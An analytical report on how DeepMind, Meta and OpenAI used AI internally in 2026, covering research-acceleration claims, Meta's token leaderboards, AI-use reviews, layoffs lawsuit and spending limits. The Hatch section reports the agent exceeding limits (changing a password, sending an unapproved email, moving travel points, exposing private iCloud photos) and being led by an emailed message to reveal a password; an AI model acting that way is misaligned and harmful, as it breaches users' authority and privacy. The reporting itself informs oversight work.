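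What counts as a "steady rate" also depends on where the trend line starts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before, with the pace changing in April 2024. Around the same time, reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, and developers made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. If a company draws its trend line only through models released after April 2024, a "steady rate" means that progress continued at the new, faster pace.

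Argon scored above DeepMind's trend. Decrypt reported that DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, not to AI speeding up the research. The explanation is plausible, because more computing power has reliably produced better models for years. To test it, outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into Argon and its predecessors, and how far above the trend Argon would have been without the increase. "Organisational investment" is also vague and could include reorganising teams around AI agents, in which case AI could have contributed to the result.

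### How AI can write most of the code without speeding up research

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Huxiu also cites, helps explain how progress can stay steady despite heavy AI use. Under this rule, the parts of a process that cannot go faster limit the speed of the whole. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if coding takes up 40% of the time needed to develop a model and AI makes it ten times faster, development becomes about 1.6 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would make development only about 1.7 times faster.

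Huxiu pointed out that training a large model takes months and enormous amounts of electricity, and that adding capacity means waiting for chips and for new data centres, which take years to build. Engineers who finish their code early may just wait longer for computing time. Checking also slows AI development, because no automatic test can establish whether a new model design is a real advance.

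The gains may also be getting harder to achieve. Huxiu argued that once researchers have found the easy improvements, each further step takes far more experiments and computing power. If so, AI could be helping a great deal while the trend looks steady, because the help only offsets the growing difficulty. DeepMind's progress would then fall below the trend if it lost its AI tools, so the absence of acceleration is only weak evidence that it doesn't depend on them.

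Other laboratories may be in a different position. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

### Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement

Less than two months after the Argon report, DeepMind's leader described a much larger role for AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu had taken over the day-to-day running of the laboratory from Hassabis in August 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Gemini 4 frontier and Hassabis forecasts*. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Huxiu, he said the process was already working inside Google,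 with one generation of AI helping to design, develop and test the next.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) added that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop future Gemini models. If that is right, it matters more than the amount of code the agents write, because computing power is scarce at every AI laboratory and senior researchers have been the ones deciding which experiments receive it.

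Much of Kavukcuoglu's statement is compatible with the October findings. AI can take part in every stage of building a model without making the whole process much faster, and a company can release models more often without improving them more per year. DeepMind may also have changed how it worked after collecting the report's data. The accounts are harder to reconcile on the cause of Argon's success. Huxiu linked the interview to the strong performance of the Gemini 4 series, to which Argon belongs, whereas DeepMind had attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisation.

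A finding of no acceleration was convenient for Google in a safety report, because its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model can greatly accelerate AI research. But talk of self-improvement made DeepMind sound ahead in an interview that investors and recruits would read. The October findings deserve more weight because they include a defined measure and figures that later data could contradict. The phrase "a major factor" has no number attached and could describe almost any tool that DeepMind's researchers use every day.

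### Which models staff used before release

Google released Argon in stages. Kavukcuoglu announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon" in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The first outside users were selected cyber defenders, who got access through the Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). On 13 October Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

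The staff who built and tested Argon must have used it before 30 September, but it is unclear whether engineers also relied on it for everyday coding. DeepMind's September figures of 91.3% and 11.9% cover a period that ended as Google announced the model, and neither figure shows which model wrote the code. DeepMind's engineers may have relied heavily on Argon before its release, or they may have used an earlier, public version of Gemini, which was much the same technology that Google's customers had.

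Kavukcuoglu's description of self-improvement also does not establish whether the laboratory depends on unreleased models. One generation of Gemini can help build the next after its own public release. The laboratory would depend on an unreleased model only if researchers used each new model before customers received it. Researchers at frontier companies often do this, according to the workshop that Toner and colleagues described, but that is evidence about the industry, not about Argon.

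Duckie and Goose are unusual because they are versions of Gemini trained on Google's internal material, so the public cannot use or test them even when the underlying model is on sale. The mandate had a direct effect here because Google told employees to use AI and largely limited them to tools in which it can install a new Gemini model before releasing it.

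## Meta: grading staff on AI use, and dropping it

Unlike Google, which let managers decide how much AI use should count in a review, Meta set one expectation for the whole company. In November 2025 Janelle Gale, its head of people, told staff in a memo that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" from 2026. Over the following months, employees competed to use the most tokens, Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce, and 26 of the people it had selected for dismissal sued. By the end of September 2026, Meta had removed AI use from its review guidance.

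### What Gale asked for

HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* says "AI-driven impact" covered how employees used AI to deliver results and whether they built tools that raised productivity. On that wording, Meta was asking for results, so an engineer who built a small agent that saved the team a day a week would score well, but one who used an assistant all day and finished nothing would not.

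Gale introduced the criterion in two steps. She excluded figures on individual usage and adoption from the 2025 reviews, which started on 8 December. But employees could describe their successes with AI in their self-reviews, and Meta promised to reward "exceptional AI-driven impact" that year. Employees who read the memo in November had a few weeks before reviews began to find a success to include.

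Gale also announced an "AI Performance Assistant" to help staff write their reviews. Some staff were already drafting them with Metamate, the company's internal chatbot. AI-assisted reviews later became part of the case against Meta's layoffs.

In January 2026, Meta introduced Checkpoint, its review system with four ratings and bonuses of up to three times the base amount. Angelo reported that Meta would review staff and pay bonuses twice a year under the system. A manager's opinion of someone's AI-driven impact could now affect that person's pay every six months.

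### Team targets, badges and dashboards

Some engineering groups also had numerical targets. Jacobs described two, based on internal documents, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of the engineers on some teams to use AI to write more than 75% of the code they committed to the company's shared codebase.

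A team can meet the 2026 target even if AI writes less than half of its code. If 20 engineers each write the same amount of code, and AI writes 76% of it for 13 of them and none for the other seven, the team meets the target with AI writing about 49% of its code. If AI wrote 74% of the code for all 20, the team would miss the target because nobody would have passed 75%. A manager who cared only about the target would push engineers just below 75% to use AI more and ignore those far below.

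The 55% target is loose in a different way, because an agent could count as having assisted whether it wrote one test or an entire feature. Google's figure of 11.9% in September 2026 covers only changes that agents made almost alone, so the two companies' percentages can't be compared.

HR Grapevine reported that Meta had an internal game for staff in general, called Level Up, which gave employees badges for reaching milestones with AI tools. Awarding a badge for trying a tool makes sense while the tool is new, but the badge does little to distinguish employees once most of them have it.

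Meta also tracked AI use on dashboards. The dashboards sorted employees by how far they had adopted Meta's AI tools, with labels such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled", according to the lawsuit quoted in *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans*. WIRED wrote that, in practice, assessing "AI-driven impact" meant assessing how much people used chatbots and agents to improve their daily work.

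### Claudeonomics

The best-known measure of AI use at Meta was an unofficial leaderboard that an employee built from company data and called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend", "Session Immortal" and "Cache Wizard". Meta had a separate official dashboard for software engineers, who generally use the most tokens, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026).

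Neither Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, made the top 250. Bosworth was still enthusiastic about heavy use, and said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. "It's like, this is easy money", he said. "Keep doing it. No limit." He did not explain how he had measured the gain, and one exceptional engineer is a poor guide to what the other 85,000 employees would do with unlimited tokens.

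Munis reported that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz that many developers were running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens and produced little or nothing. Employees could look up each other's AI prompts, and they found that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. One developer also blamed some service outages on careless AI-generated code.

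Orosz spoke to only a few engineers, so their accounts can't show what share of its tokens Meta wasted. But they described records that any colleague could check, which makes the claim about the top of the leaderboard more credible than an office rumor.

A long-serving engineer suggested to Orosz another explanation for the waste, that the leaderboard was an expensive way to collect training data. More AI use produces more records of real programming work, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. Meta did want such data, and in April it began recording what US staff did on their computers in order to train agents. But the theory fits the official dashboards better than Claudeonomics, which an employee built independently. The engineer was also guessing at the motive and acknowledged that nobody had stated it.

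The Information, a technology news site, revealed the leaderboard on 6 April 2026. Two days later it was gone, replaced by a notice explaining that someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked, while Orosz described the removal as Meta's decision after a backlash on social media. Meta kept its official dashboard.

### What 60 trillion tokens cost

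Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to a report in The Information that Orosz quoted. The top user accounted for 281 billion, nearly 0.5% of the total and about 400 times the average per employee. That user averaged about 108,000 tokens a second over the 30 days. Nobody can read that fast, so nearly all of this user's text must have passed between agents and the model without a person seeing it.

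Estimates of the cost vary widely. Orosz calculated that the total token use would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, which implies about $15 per million tokens. Orosz suggested that Meta probably got a discount but could still have paid $100 million or more, which implies about $1.70 per million or more. Munis used $5 per million to estimate that the top user might have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

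| Price per million tokens | All staff | Top user | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15, from Orosz's public-price estimate | $900 million | $4.2 million | $10,600 |
| $5, from Munis | $300 million | $1.4 million | $3,500 |
| $1.66, from Orosz's discounted estimate | $100 million | $470,000 | $1,200 |

Much of the gap between $5 and $15 probably comes from how suppliers charge. They usually charge several times more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and much less for text it has read recently and temporarily stored in a cache. An agent working on a large program uses most of its tokens to reread code and its own earlier steps, so the average price could be nearer $5 than $15, or even lower, before any discount.

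These figures are estimates, not Meta's actual bill, and they assume that every token went through Claude at Anthropic's prices, though Meta's staff had other models too. Even the lowest estimate would have come to $1.2 billion a year if use had continued at that rate. At $5 per million tokens, Meta's top user would have cost 50 times as much as the Microsoft employee whose AI use made headlines for costing $28,000 in a month.

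### Goodhart's law

What happened to Meta's token counts is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original point in the 1970s about monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down when governments used them to try to steer the economy.

Suppose two engineers have to fix the same fault in a payment page. Priya finds the two relevant files herself and gives an agent a precise instruction, and the agent uses 40,000 tokens. Tom runs five agents overnight on the company's entire codebase and keeps one of their five answers, using 20 million tokens. The two repairs are identical, but at $5 per million tokens Priya's costs 20 cents and Tom's costs $100, and a leaderboard that counts tokens would give Tom 500 times Priya's score.

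Before engineers were ranked by how many AI tokens they used, a token count would have given their manager some useful information. Engineers had no reason to use AI except that it helped, so heavy users were probably getting a lot of help. Once the ranking exists, a high count could mean that an engineer is doing a lot of useful work with AI, working inefficiently, or deliberately running up the total, and the manager can't tell which from the number. Engineers who don't run up their totals now risk looking like they avoid AI.

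Competition alone can also push up AI usage. At Salesforce, a business software company, employees could look up each other's spending on AI coding tools. An engineer there told Orosz that many developers found the average and then used enough tokens to finish slightly above it. If everyone does this, the average rises and everyone has to spend more the next month to stay above it, even with no more work to do.

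Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had a token leaderboard in 2025 and avoided most of these problems, in Orosz's view. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were building, so anyone wasting tokens risked an embarrassing conversation. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cut off a person's access when their spending jumped within a day, which caught runaway agents. Thawar learned more from seeing whose tokens were the most expensive than from seeing who used the most, because the people with expensive tokens tended to be doing difficult, interesting work.

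Gale's original criterion was less exposed to Goodhart's law than a token count, because employees cannot produce a real improvement by leaving an agent running overnight. But it depended on managers judging results, which is harder than counting tokens. Employees who saw dashboards, badges and labels could reasonably conclude that their managers would look at usage instead.

### The May layoffs

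In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. On 20 May it notified the people it had selected and cut off their system access. They stayed on the payroll until 22 July or later. Meta moved another 7,000 employees to different jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

Meta earned more than $26 billion in the first three months of the year, mostly from advertising. But it planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025, and savings from the layoffs would help pay for that. Staff were already unhappy, and one posted a meme on an internal forum that read "0 days since our last nonsense".

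Staff had heard all winter that AI use was a core expectation, so the obvious question for them was whether it had helped decide who kept their jobs.

### The lawsuit

Twenty-six current and former Meta employees, including engineers, managers, researchers and designers, sued the company anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July. All had taken or requested legally protected leave, or asked for a disability accommodation, within the previous two years. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that eight were women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four were men who had taken parental leave. One man said his manager had warned him that taking medical leave would put him on the layoff list.

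The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a "constellation" of AI systems to score, rank and select people for dismissal. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, listed the systems they named:

- Metamate
- "second brain" agents that employees had trained on their own messages and documents
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content, browsing and email
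- dashboards of token use
- AI-assisted tools for performance reviews

They argue that total token counts make employees who take leave look like lighter users of AI. Suppose two employees each use 10 million tokens per week worked. Over a 26-week half-year, one works throughout and uses 260 million, while the other takes 12 weeks of parental leave and uses 140 million. A dashboard of totals would show the parent using 46% less AI, though the two work in the same way. Dividing each total by the number of weeks worked would remove the difference.

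The plaintiffs say that Meta did not correct its AI-adoption scores for leave. One alleges that her score fell after her leave because the system counted her absence as a gap in use instead of excluding those weeks, according to Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*. Labels such as "AI Native" could penalise people in the same way if Meta based them on recent use. Some of the plaintiffs were away while colleagues were competing on Claudeonomics, which would have widened the gap between them.

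### The laws behind the claims

The complaint contains 21 legal claims, but most rely on one of two arguments. The first concerns leave. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible workers time off for serious illness, a new child or the care of a relative, and employers may not count that leave against them in any employment decision. If leave caused someone's low token count, and the low count helped put them on the list, then Meta counted the leave against them, even if nobody intended to. The plaintiffs also rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act and state laws on leave and disability.

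The plaintiffs' other argument is disparate impact, a doctrine the US Supreme Court recognised in 1971. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a rule that looks neutral can be illegal discrimination if it disadvantages one protected group much more than others and the job doesn't require it. Women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave than men, so the plaintiffs argue that scores which fall during leave discriminate against women. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still file their own.

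The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of failing to test its systems for bias under newer rules in California and New York City, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025, a month before Gale's memo. They forbid employers to use automated systems that produce a disparate impact based on sex or disability, as Carlton Fields explained.

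### Meta's denial

Meta says that people, not AI, chose whom to lay off. In a sworn statement, Linh Doan, a Meta human resources director, said they considered job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and how efficiently reporting lines were arranged. She did not list AI use among these factors. She also said that Meta had not selected any of the 26 plaintiffs because of leave, disability or another protected characteristic.

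Her statement does not fully answer the plaintiffs' argument, because they also say performance reviews took AI adoption into account, as Wiessner reported. If they are right, a manager who looked only at past ratings would still have relied partly on AI use. Holland & Hart, a law firm that advises employers, similarly warned that a manager who simply approves a ranking built on flawed data adds little protection.

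The timing helps Meta. In May 2026 the first review cycle under Checkpoint was presumably still running, so managers would have had ratings from 2025 and earlier. Gale had excluded usage figures from the 2025 reviews. Managers could still reward AI-driven impact, so AI could have influenced those ratings, but probably much less than after a full year of the new criterion. The timing doesn't weaken the allegation that Meta fed dashboard data directly into the selection, but no public evidence supports that allegation so far.

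### Where the case stands

The plaintiffs' contracts require arbitration, so they went to court only to keep their jobs until the arbitrators decided. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order keeping them employed, mainly because he thought most of the harm could be remedied later.

The plaintiffs had claimed five kinds of irreparable harm. Orrick found that money or similar remedies could make up for four, including lost health insurance, leave and shares, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. "Loss of immigration is different", he wrote. Four plaintiffs held visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain how it had selected those four.

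Orrick wrote in the order that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", which is a lower standard than showing that they would probably win. He accepted Meta's account only for now, adding that lawyers would need to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses during arbitration (Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*).

At the next hearing, on 24 August, Orrick was more sceptical. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports him saying that the evidence did not persuade him the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, and that they would probably not get a longer-lasting order to protect their jobs. He thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of how Meta chose whom to lay off. WIRED still described the case as ongoing in September.

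An audit could show whether token use affected the layoffs, but the public might never see it, because the arbitration hearings are confidential. Christine Webber, a civil rights lawyer, told Reuters that even a worker who proved that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer who spoke to Black, expected the arbitrators' decisions to have little effect on later cases, even if the employees won.

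### The September reversal

In September 2026 Meta told employees that their reviews would no longer depend on how much they used AI tools, according to three recipients of the message who spoke to WIRED. In new guidance, Meta replaced references to "usage of AI" and being "AI Native" with a statement that results "can be supported by AI or other means". The company also told engineers that it would not use adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate their impact, The Information reported.

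Meta's change was a clearer break than Amazon's a month later, when Amazon criticised token counts but still let managers consult them. Some Meta employees told WIRED that the change was subtle but welcome, because they no longer felt pressure to use AI where it made no sense.

Meta presented the new guidance as a clarification. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" to evaluate performance. That is hard to reconcile with WIRED's report that Meta had to remove the label from its own review guidance. Perhaps managers ignored the labels in the guidance, or perhaps Clayton meant that the labels alone never determined a rating. Meta also had a legal reason to deny any change, since the plaintiffs were arguing that AI adoption had affected their reviews.

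Meta gave no other public reason for the change. It had already rationed AI use to control costs, and Reuters had just reported that Meta had called off another large round of layoffs, partly because heavy reliance on AI had led to more software bugs. The costs, the bugs and the lawsuit could each have made high token counts look less attractive.

Employees told WIRED that their token use was still surging because they had begun testing Hatch, an unreleased Meta agent that uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding assistants. Meta encouraged but did not require them to try it. Some used it to book personal appointments, while others worried about their privacy or the cost of automating small tasks. Employees also believed that managers still wanted to see them use AI well.

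Hatch arrived at about the same time as the new guidance and could have hidden a fall in tokenmaxxing, so the rise doesn't show that the old criterion had no effect. But it does show that a company can remove AI use from its reviews and still see consumption grow by giving staff a more demanding tool. Meta was also reorganising ordinary office work around agents. That same week its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company was moving from Google Chat to Slack because Slack was "the strongest platform available today for agents", according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*. The move would put agents in the program employees used to message their colleagues, including employees who had never cared about the leaderboard.

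## Meta: spending limits and the move to in-house tools

When Janelle Gale asked Meta's staff for "AI-driven impact", they could use Meta's own models or tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Engineers relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for programming. Within months Meta was spending so much on a competitor's models that it made plans to limit AI use and began steering engineers towards its own coding tool.

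### A large customer of Anthropic

Meta's engineers began using Claude Code heavily at the start of 2026, just as the new review criterion took effect. Around April, executives discussed a projection that the company could spend up to $10 billion a year on Anthropic's models, according to TNW's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models*. The article summarised a New York Times report based on anonymous sources. Anthropic estimated in July that its annual revenue would pass $65 billion, so Meta might have supplied about 15% of it.

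The mandate probably added to this spending, but engineers at other companies were also turning to Claude. Uber and ServiceNow, a business software company, used up their annual budgets for Anthropic's tools in the first few months of 2026, according to The Information's *Tokenminimizing*. Meta's review criterion and leaderboard gave employees another reason to use their preferred tool more, and Meta did not limit their spending at first.

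Meta cut some of its spending on Anthropic over the summer but was still paying the company hundreds of millions of dollars a month, TNW reported. At that rate, Meta would spend at least $2.4 billion a year even while trying to economise, so Claude was probably hard to replace. But Claude was a released product, so the risk to Meta was commercial, and Meta had already had a similar problem with another supplier.

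### Google limits Gemini

Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. The shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised but could not verify. Other customers also received less than they wanted, but Meta was affected more because its demand was exceptionally high.

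Meta had been using Gemini for content moderation and safety processes, but shifted work to its own Muse Spark model in response to Google's limits on its access, according to TNW's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). Techzine reported that the limits were still in place at the end of June and that Meta had asked employees to use tokens more sparingly.

If the report is right, Meta depended on Gemini to some extent, because work slowed when the supply ran short. Microsoft's engineers, by contrast, lost Claude Code without any reported stoppage. But Meta's own systems moderate posts for its users, and the company would need a model for that even if no employee used a chatbot. The delays are therefore weak evidence of the staff mandate's effects.

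### The June memo

Andrew Bosworth had talked of unlimited spending on his best engineer, but by April he was already more cautious. The Information reported that in a memo that month he asked staff to use AI tools only for work the tools improved, and warned that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact". By then the leaderboard's total had climbed from 60.2 trillion tokens to 73.7 trillion.

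On 9 June Meta sent about 6,000 employees a memo about the cost of internal AI use. The company was "tracking to spend billions on internal use alone in 2026", according to the text The Information obtained, and individuals and teams could not see or control much of what they used. A team had built AI Gateway, a central dashboard that shows AI use and spending. Meta planned to add automatic alerts for sudden jumps in spending, and to use the records to forecast costs, plan computing capacity and negotiate with suppliers. It expected to manage tokens through budgets and allocations in 2027.

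Shopify had used similar alerts to catch runaway agents. AI Gateway could give Meta the same protection, but it also gave managers another count of each person's AI use. Employees who had worried about using too little AI now had to consider whether their use was excessive. Three months later, Meta dropped counts of AI use from its reviews.

Some accounts put the projected cost far higher than the "billions" in the memo. BestHub, a technology site, wrote that Meta expected to spend "tens of billions of dollars". The larger figure probably began as a mistranslation from Chinese, which counts large numbers in units of 100 million. The phrase 数十亿美元, which appears in 机器之心's *员工骂高管、限token使用量、扎克伯格承认犯错* (2026) ("Staff curse executives, token limits, Zuckerberg admits mistakes"), literally means "several tens of hundred-millions of dollars". That is billions, but a careless translator can easily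 render it as "tens of billions".

Meta's token use also suggests annual spending in the billions of dollars. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis assumed, 73.7 trillion tokens every 30 days would cost about $4.5 billion a year. For that many tokens to cost $20 billion, Meta would have had to pay about $22 per million, well above even the $15 implied by Orosz's estimate at public prices. Meta's $10 billion projection was an upper estimate for Anthropic alone, made before the company cut back.

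On its second-quarter earnings call in July, Meta (2026) said its quarterly expenses had risen 55% in a year, to $42 billion. It named "third-party AI token costs" as one of four main reasons, alongside pay, infrastructure and legal costs, but gave no separate figure for token costs.

### MetaCode

Meta also used the June memo to prepare staff for a move from outside coding tools to MetaCode, its internal coding assistant (formerly Devmate). The company did not ban the outside tools, and said employees would keep getting new models from other suppliers. The Decoder noted that Meta's own models were not yet competitive with the best, so a ban would have left engineers with a weaker tool.

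A new division, Applied AI Engineering, was responsible for improving MetaCode. Its engineers wrote programming challenges for MetaCode to solve and used the results to train it by reinforcement learning. In July the division's head, Maher Saba, asked engineers across Meta to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode. When MetaCode made a mistake, they were to fix it and submit the correction, according to The Information's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Engineers earned coloured badges for their internal profiles based on how many changes they contributed.

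Saba told staff that MetaCode had about 7,000 weekly users and that their corrections had led to more than 800 fixes. Those users made up less than a tenth of Meta's workforce, although many of the other employees were not programmers. They also hadn't necessarily stopped using Claude. An engineer who made 20 code changes a week could satisfy Saba by using MetaCode for one and Claude for the other 19.

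Saba requested a small quota, with no reported penalty for missing it. The request could still do more than Gale's broad criterion to make staff rely on an unreleased model, because Saba named a tool in which Meta can install a new model before customers get it.

There is no public evidence that this happened in the summer of 2026. Saba said the corrections had already improved Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July and sells to outside developers. He also planned to use them to train a model known internally as Watermelon, which Meta hoped would match Anthropic's strongest model. But engineers don't have to use Watermelon for Meta to train it on their corrections. Those who moved from Claude to MetaCode may have switched from one publicly available model to another.

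News Central TV's *Meta Joins AI Coding Race* reported that in August Meta launched a test version of Muse Code, a coding agent for the public. By the end of the summer, Meta's own staff were increasingly using it instead of Anthropic's tools. The switch had attractions besides saving money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI products, told some employees that Meta could reduce Anthropic's revenue before the sale by using only its own coding tools or OpenAI's, two people told the New York Times.

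### Hatch, from staff test to public release

Hatch is Meta's agent for personal errands, modelled on OpenClaw, a popular agent that can operate a person's computer and accounts. In July 2026 Meta offered Hatch to employees outside its AI laboratory, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta is testing Hatch with employees* (2026), which summarised a memo that Business Insider obtained.

Hatch has its own virtual machine, with a web browser, in Meta's data centres. It can fill in forms, buy things and carry out long research tasks, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Users can connect it to their email, calendar and apps such as Spotify and OpenTable, so they could ask it to find a free evening and book a table for dinner. Meta told staff that Hatch would ask before doing anything sensitive.

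Meta encouraged employees to try Hatch but did not require it. WIRED reported that some hesitated to connect their personal accounts because they worried about privacy or about the agent damaging something important. Testing justified some of that caution. Hatch changed the password on one employee's health-tracking account, sent an email it had been told to get approved first, and moved another tester's travel points into a hotel account instead of booking a room, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026), citing The Information. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, got Hatch to reveal a password just by emailing an account it could read.

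Meta released the agent in the United States on 8 September under the name Muse, with a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described a separate system, Sentinel, that checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Meta did not want Sentinel to ask about every small step, because people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

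One tester wrote that Muse had been so useful on a three-week honeymoon that it became "the third participant". But employees were still finding faults in the week of the launch. Another tester had seen an agent get around its restrictions and expose someone's private iCloud photos, according to internal posts that Paul described for Reuters.

Hatch was still unreleased during about two months of wider staff testing. Four people told the New York Times that Meta used Anthropic's models to power and test it, and planned to switch to its own latest model for the public launch. Employees testing Hatch could therefore have been using Claude. They used Hatch mainly for private errands, so withdrawing it would hardly have affected Meta's work.

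### The Model Capability Initiative

Employees had another reason to distrust Hatch. In April 2026, Meta had begun installing software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in selected apps and websites. It called the programme the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI.

Meta intended the recordings to teach agents ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut. Language models learn mainly from text, and finished documents record almost none of the clicks that produced them. Meta told staff they could help its models improve "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). In a memo quoted by Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth described a future in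 which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Staff were therefore helping to train systems that could take over much of their work, a month before Meta laid off a tenth of them.

Nearly 2,000 workers reportedly opposed the programme, Turner wrote in *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access*. Some objected to the loss of privacy. Others complained that the software drained their batteries and used too much internet data, and Meta promised changes in response, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*.

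Meta paused MCI on 22 June, after discovering that anyone at the company could read sensitive data the programme had collected (TNW's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026)). HR Brew reported that the exposed material included transcripts, employees' conversations and performance data, as well as one person's tax and medical records. Meta said it had no sign that employees had improperly accessed the data. The programme was still on hold in September.

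When MCI began, Meta told The Verge that it would use the recordings only to train models. The employees who sued in July alleged that Meta also used keystrokes and screen content to score their productivity, which Meta denies. Even if Meta did not score productivity, employees learned from the leak that material gathered for training could reach colleagues and managers.

### Did Meta want the use for its training data?

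The long-serving engineer who spoke to Gergely Orosz during the token race had only guessed that Meta tolerated the waste to get training data. Saba's later request that staff use MetaCode is the best evidence for this idea, because he said openly that the corrections would improve Meta's models.

An engineer might ask MetaCode to stop a form from accepting an empty date, find that it changed the wrong field, and submit corrected code. Meta would then have a real request, a failed attempt and an answer checked by a professional, which it could use to train the model to prefer the correct answer. If 7,000 engineers each supplied one such example a week, Meta would have about 90,000 after three months.

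Meta clearly wanted this kind of data. It recorded staff through MCI, and in May Orosz reported that the company was forcibly assigning engineers to data labelling, which means preparing and marking examples for models to learn from.

But the earlier token race was a poor way to collect training data. Much of the use went through Claude, and training a model on a rival's answers is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Meta worried about doing this by accident, so it strictly limited how engineers in Applied AI Engineering used Claude Code and Codex. Some teams had to pause tasks because the tools' output might enter Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies", according to internal documents obtained by The Information. Meta could still have learned from what its own staff typed or from code they wrote by hand. But an agent that runs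 all night on a pointless task produces neither of these, and no staff corrections to learn from.

The June memo also fits badly with a plan to collect as much data as possible, since Meta wanted to limit total use. It fits better with a plan to buy less from Anthropic and get more useful corrections from MetaCode. The engineer's explanation is therefore convincing for the MetaCode drive of July 2026, but weak for the token race in the months before. The MetaCode drive also made Meta depend in turn on its engineers, because it needed their regular use of one model to help train the next.

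## OpenAI: making agents the first resort for technical work

In February 2026, OpenAI set itself a much broader goal than Meta did that July, when Meta asked its engineers to make one code change a week with its own agent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, described on X how the company was reorganising its teams around Codex, its coding agent. He gave two targets, both due by 31 March.

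One of OpenAI's goals was for staff to turn to an agent first for any technical task, before opening a code editor or command-line terminal. For example, an engineer with a failed test would start by asking Codex for the cause instead of reading through the file.

Brockman's other target was for the default way of using agents to pass an explicit safety evaluation while being useful enough that most work needed no extra permissions. An agent that can run commands can also delete files or send data outside the company, so companies usually confine it to certain folders and make it ask before going further. If it asks too often, people stop reading its requests, as Meta feared with Muse, or give it blanket permission. Meeting both requirements is harder than meeting either one alone, which could be done by blocking almost everything or allowing almost everything.

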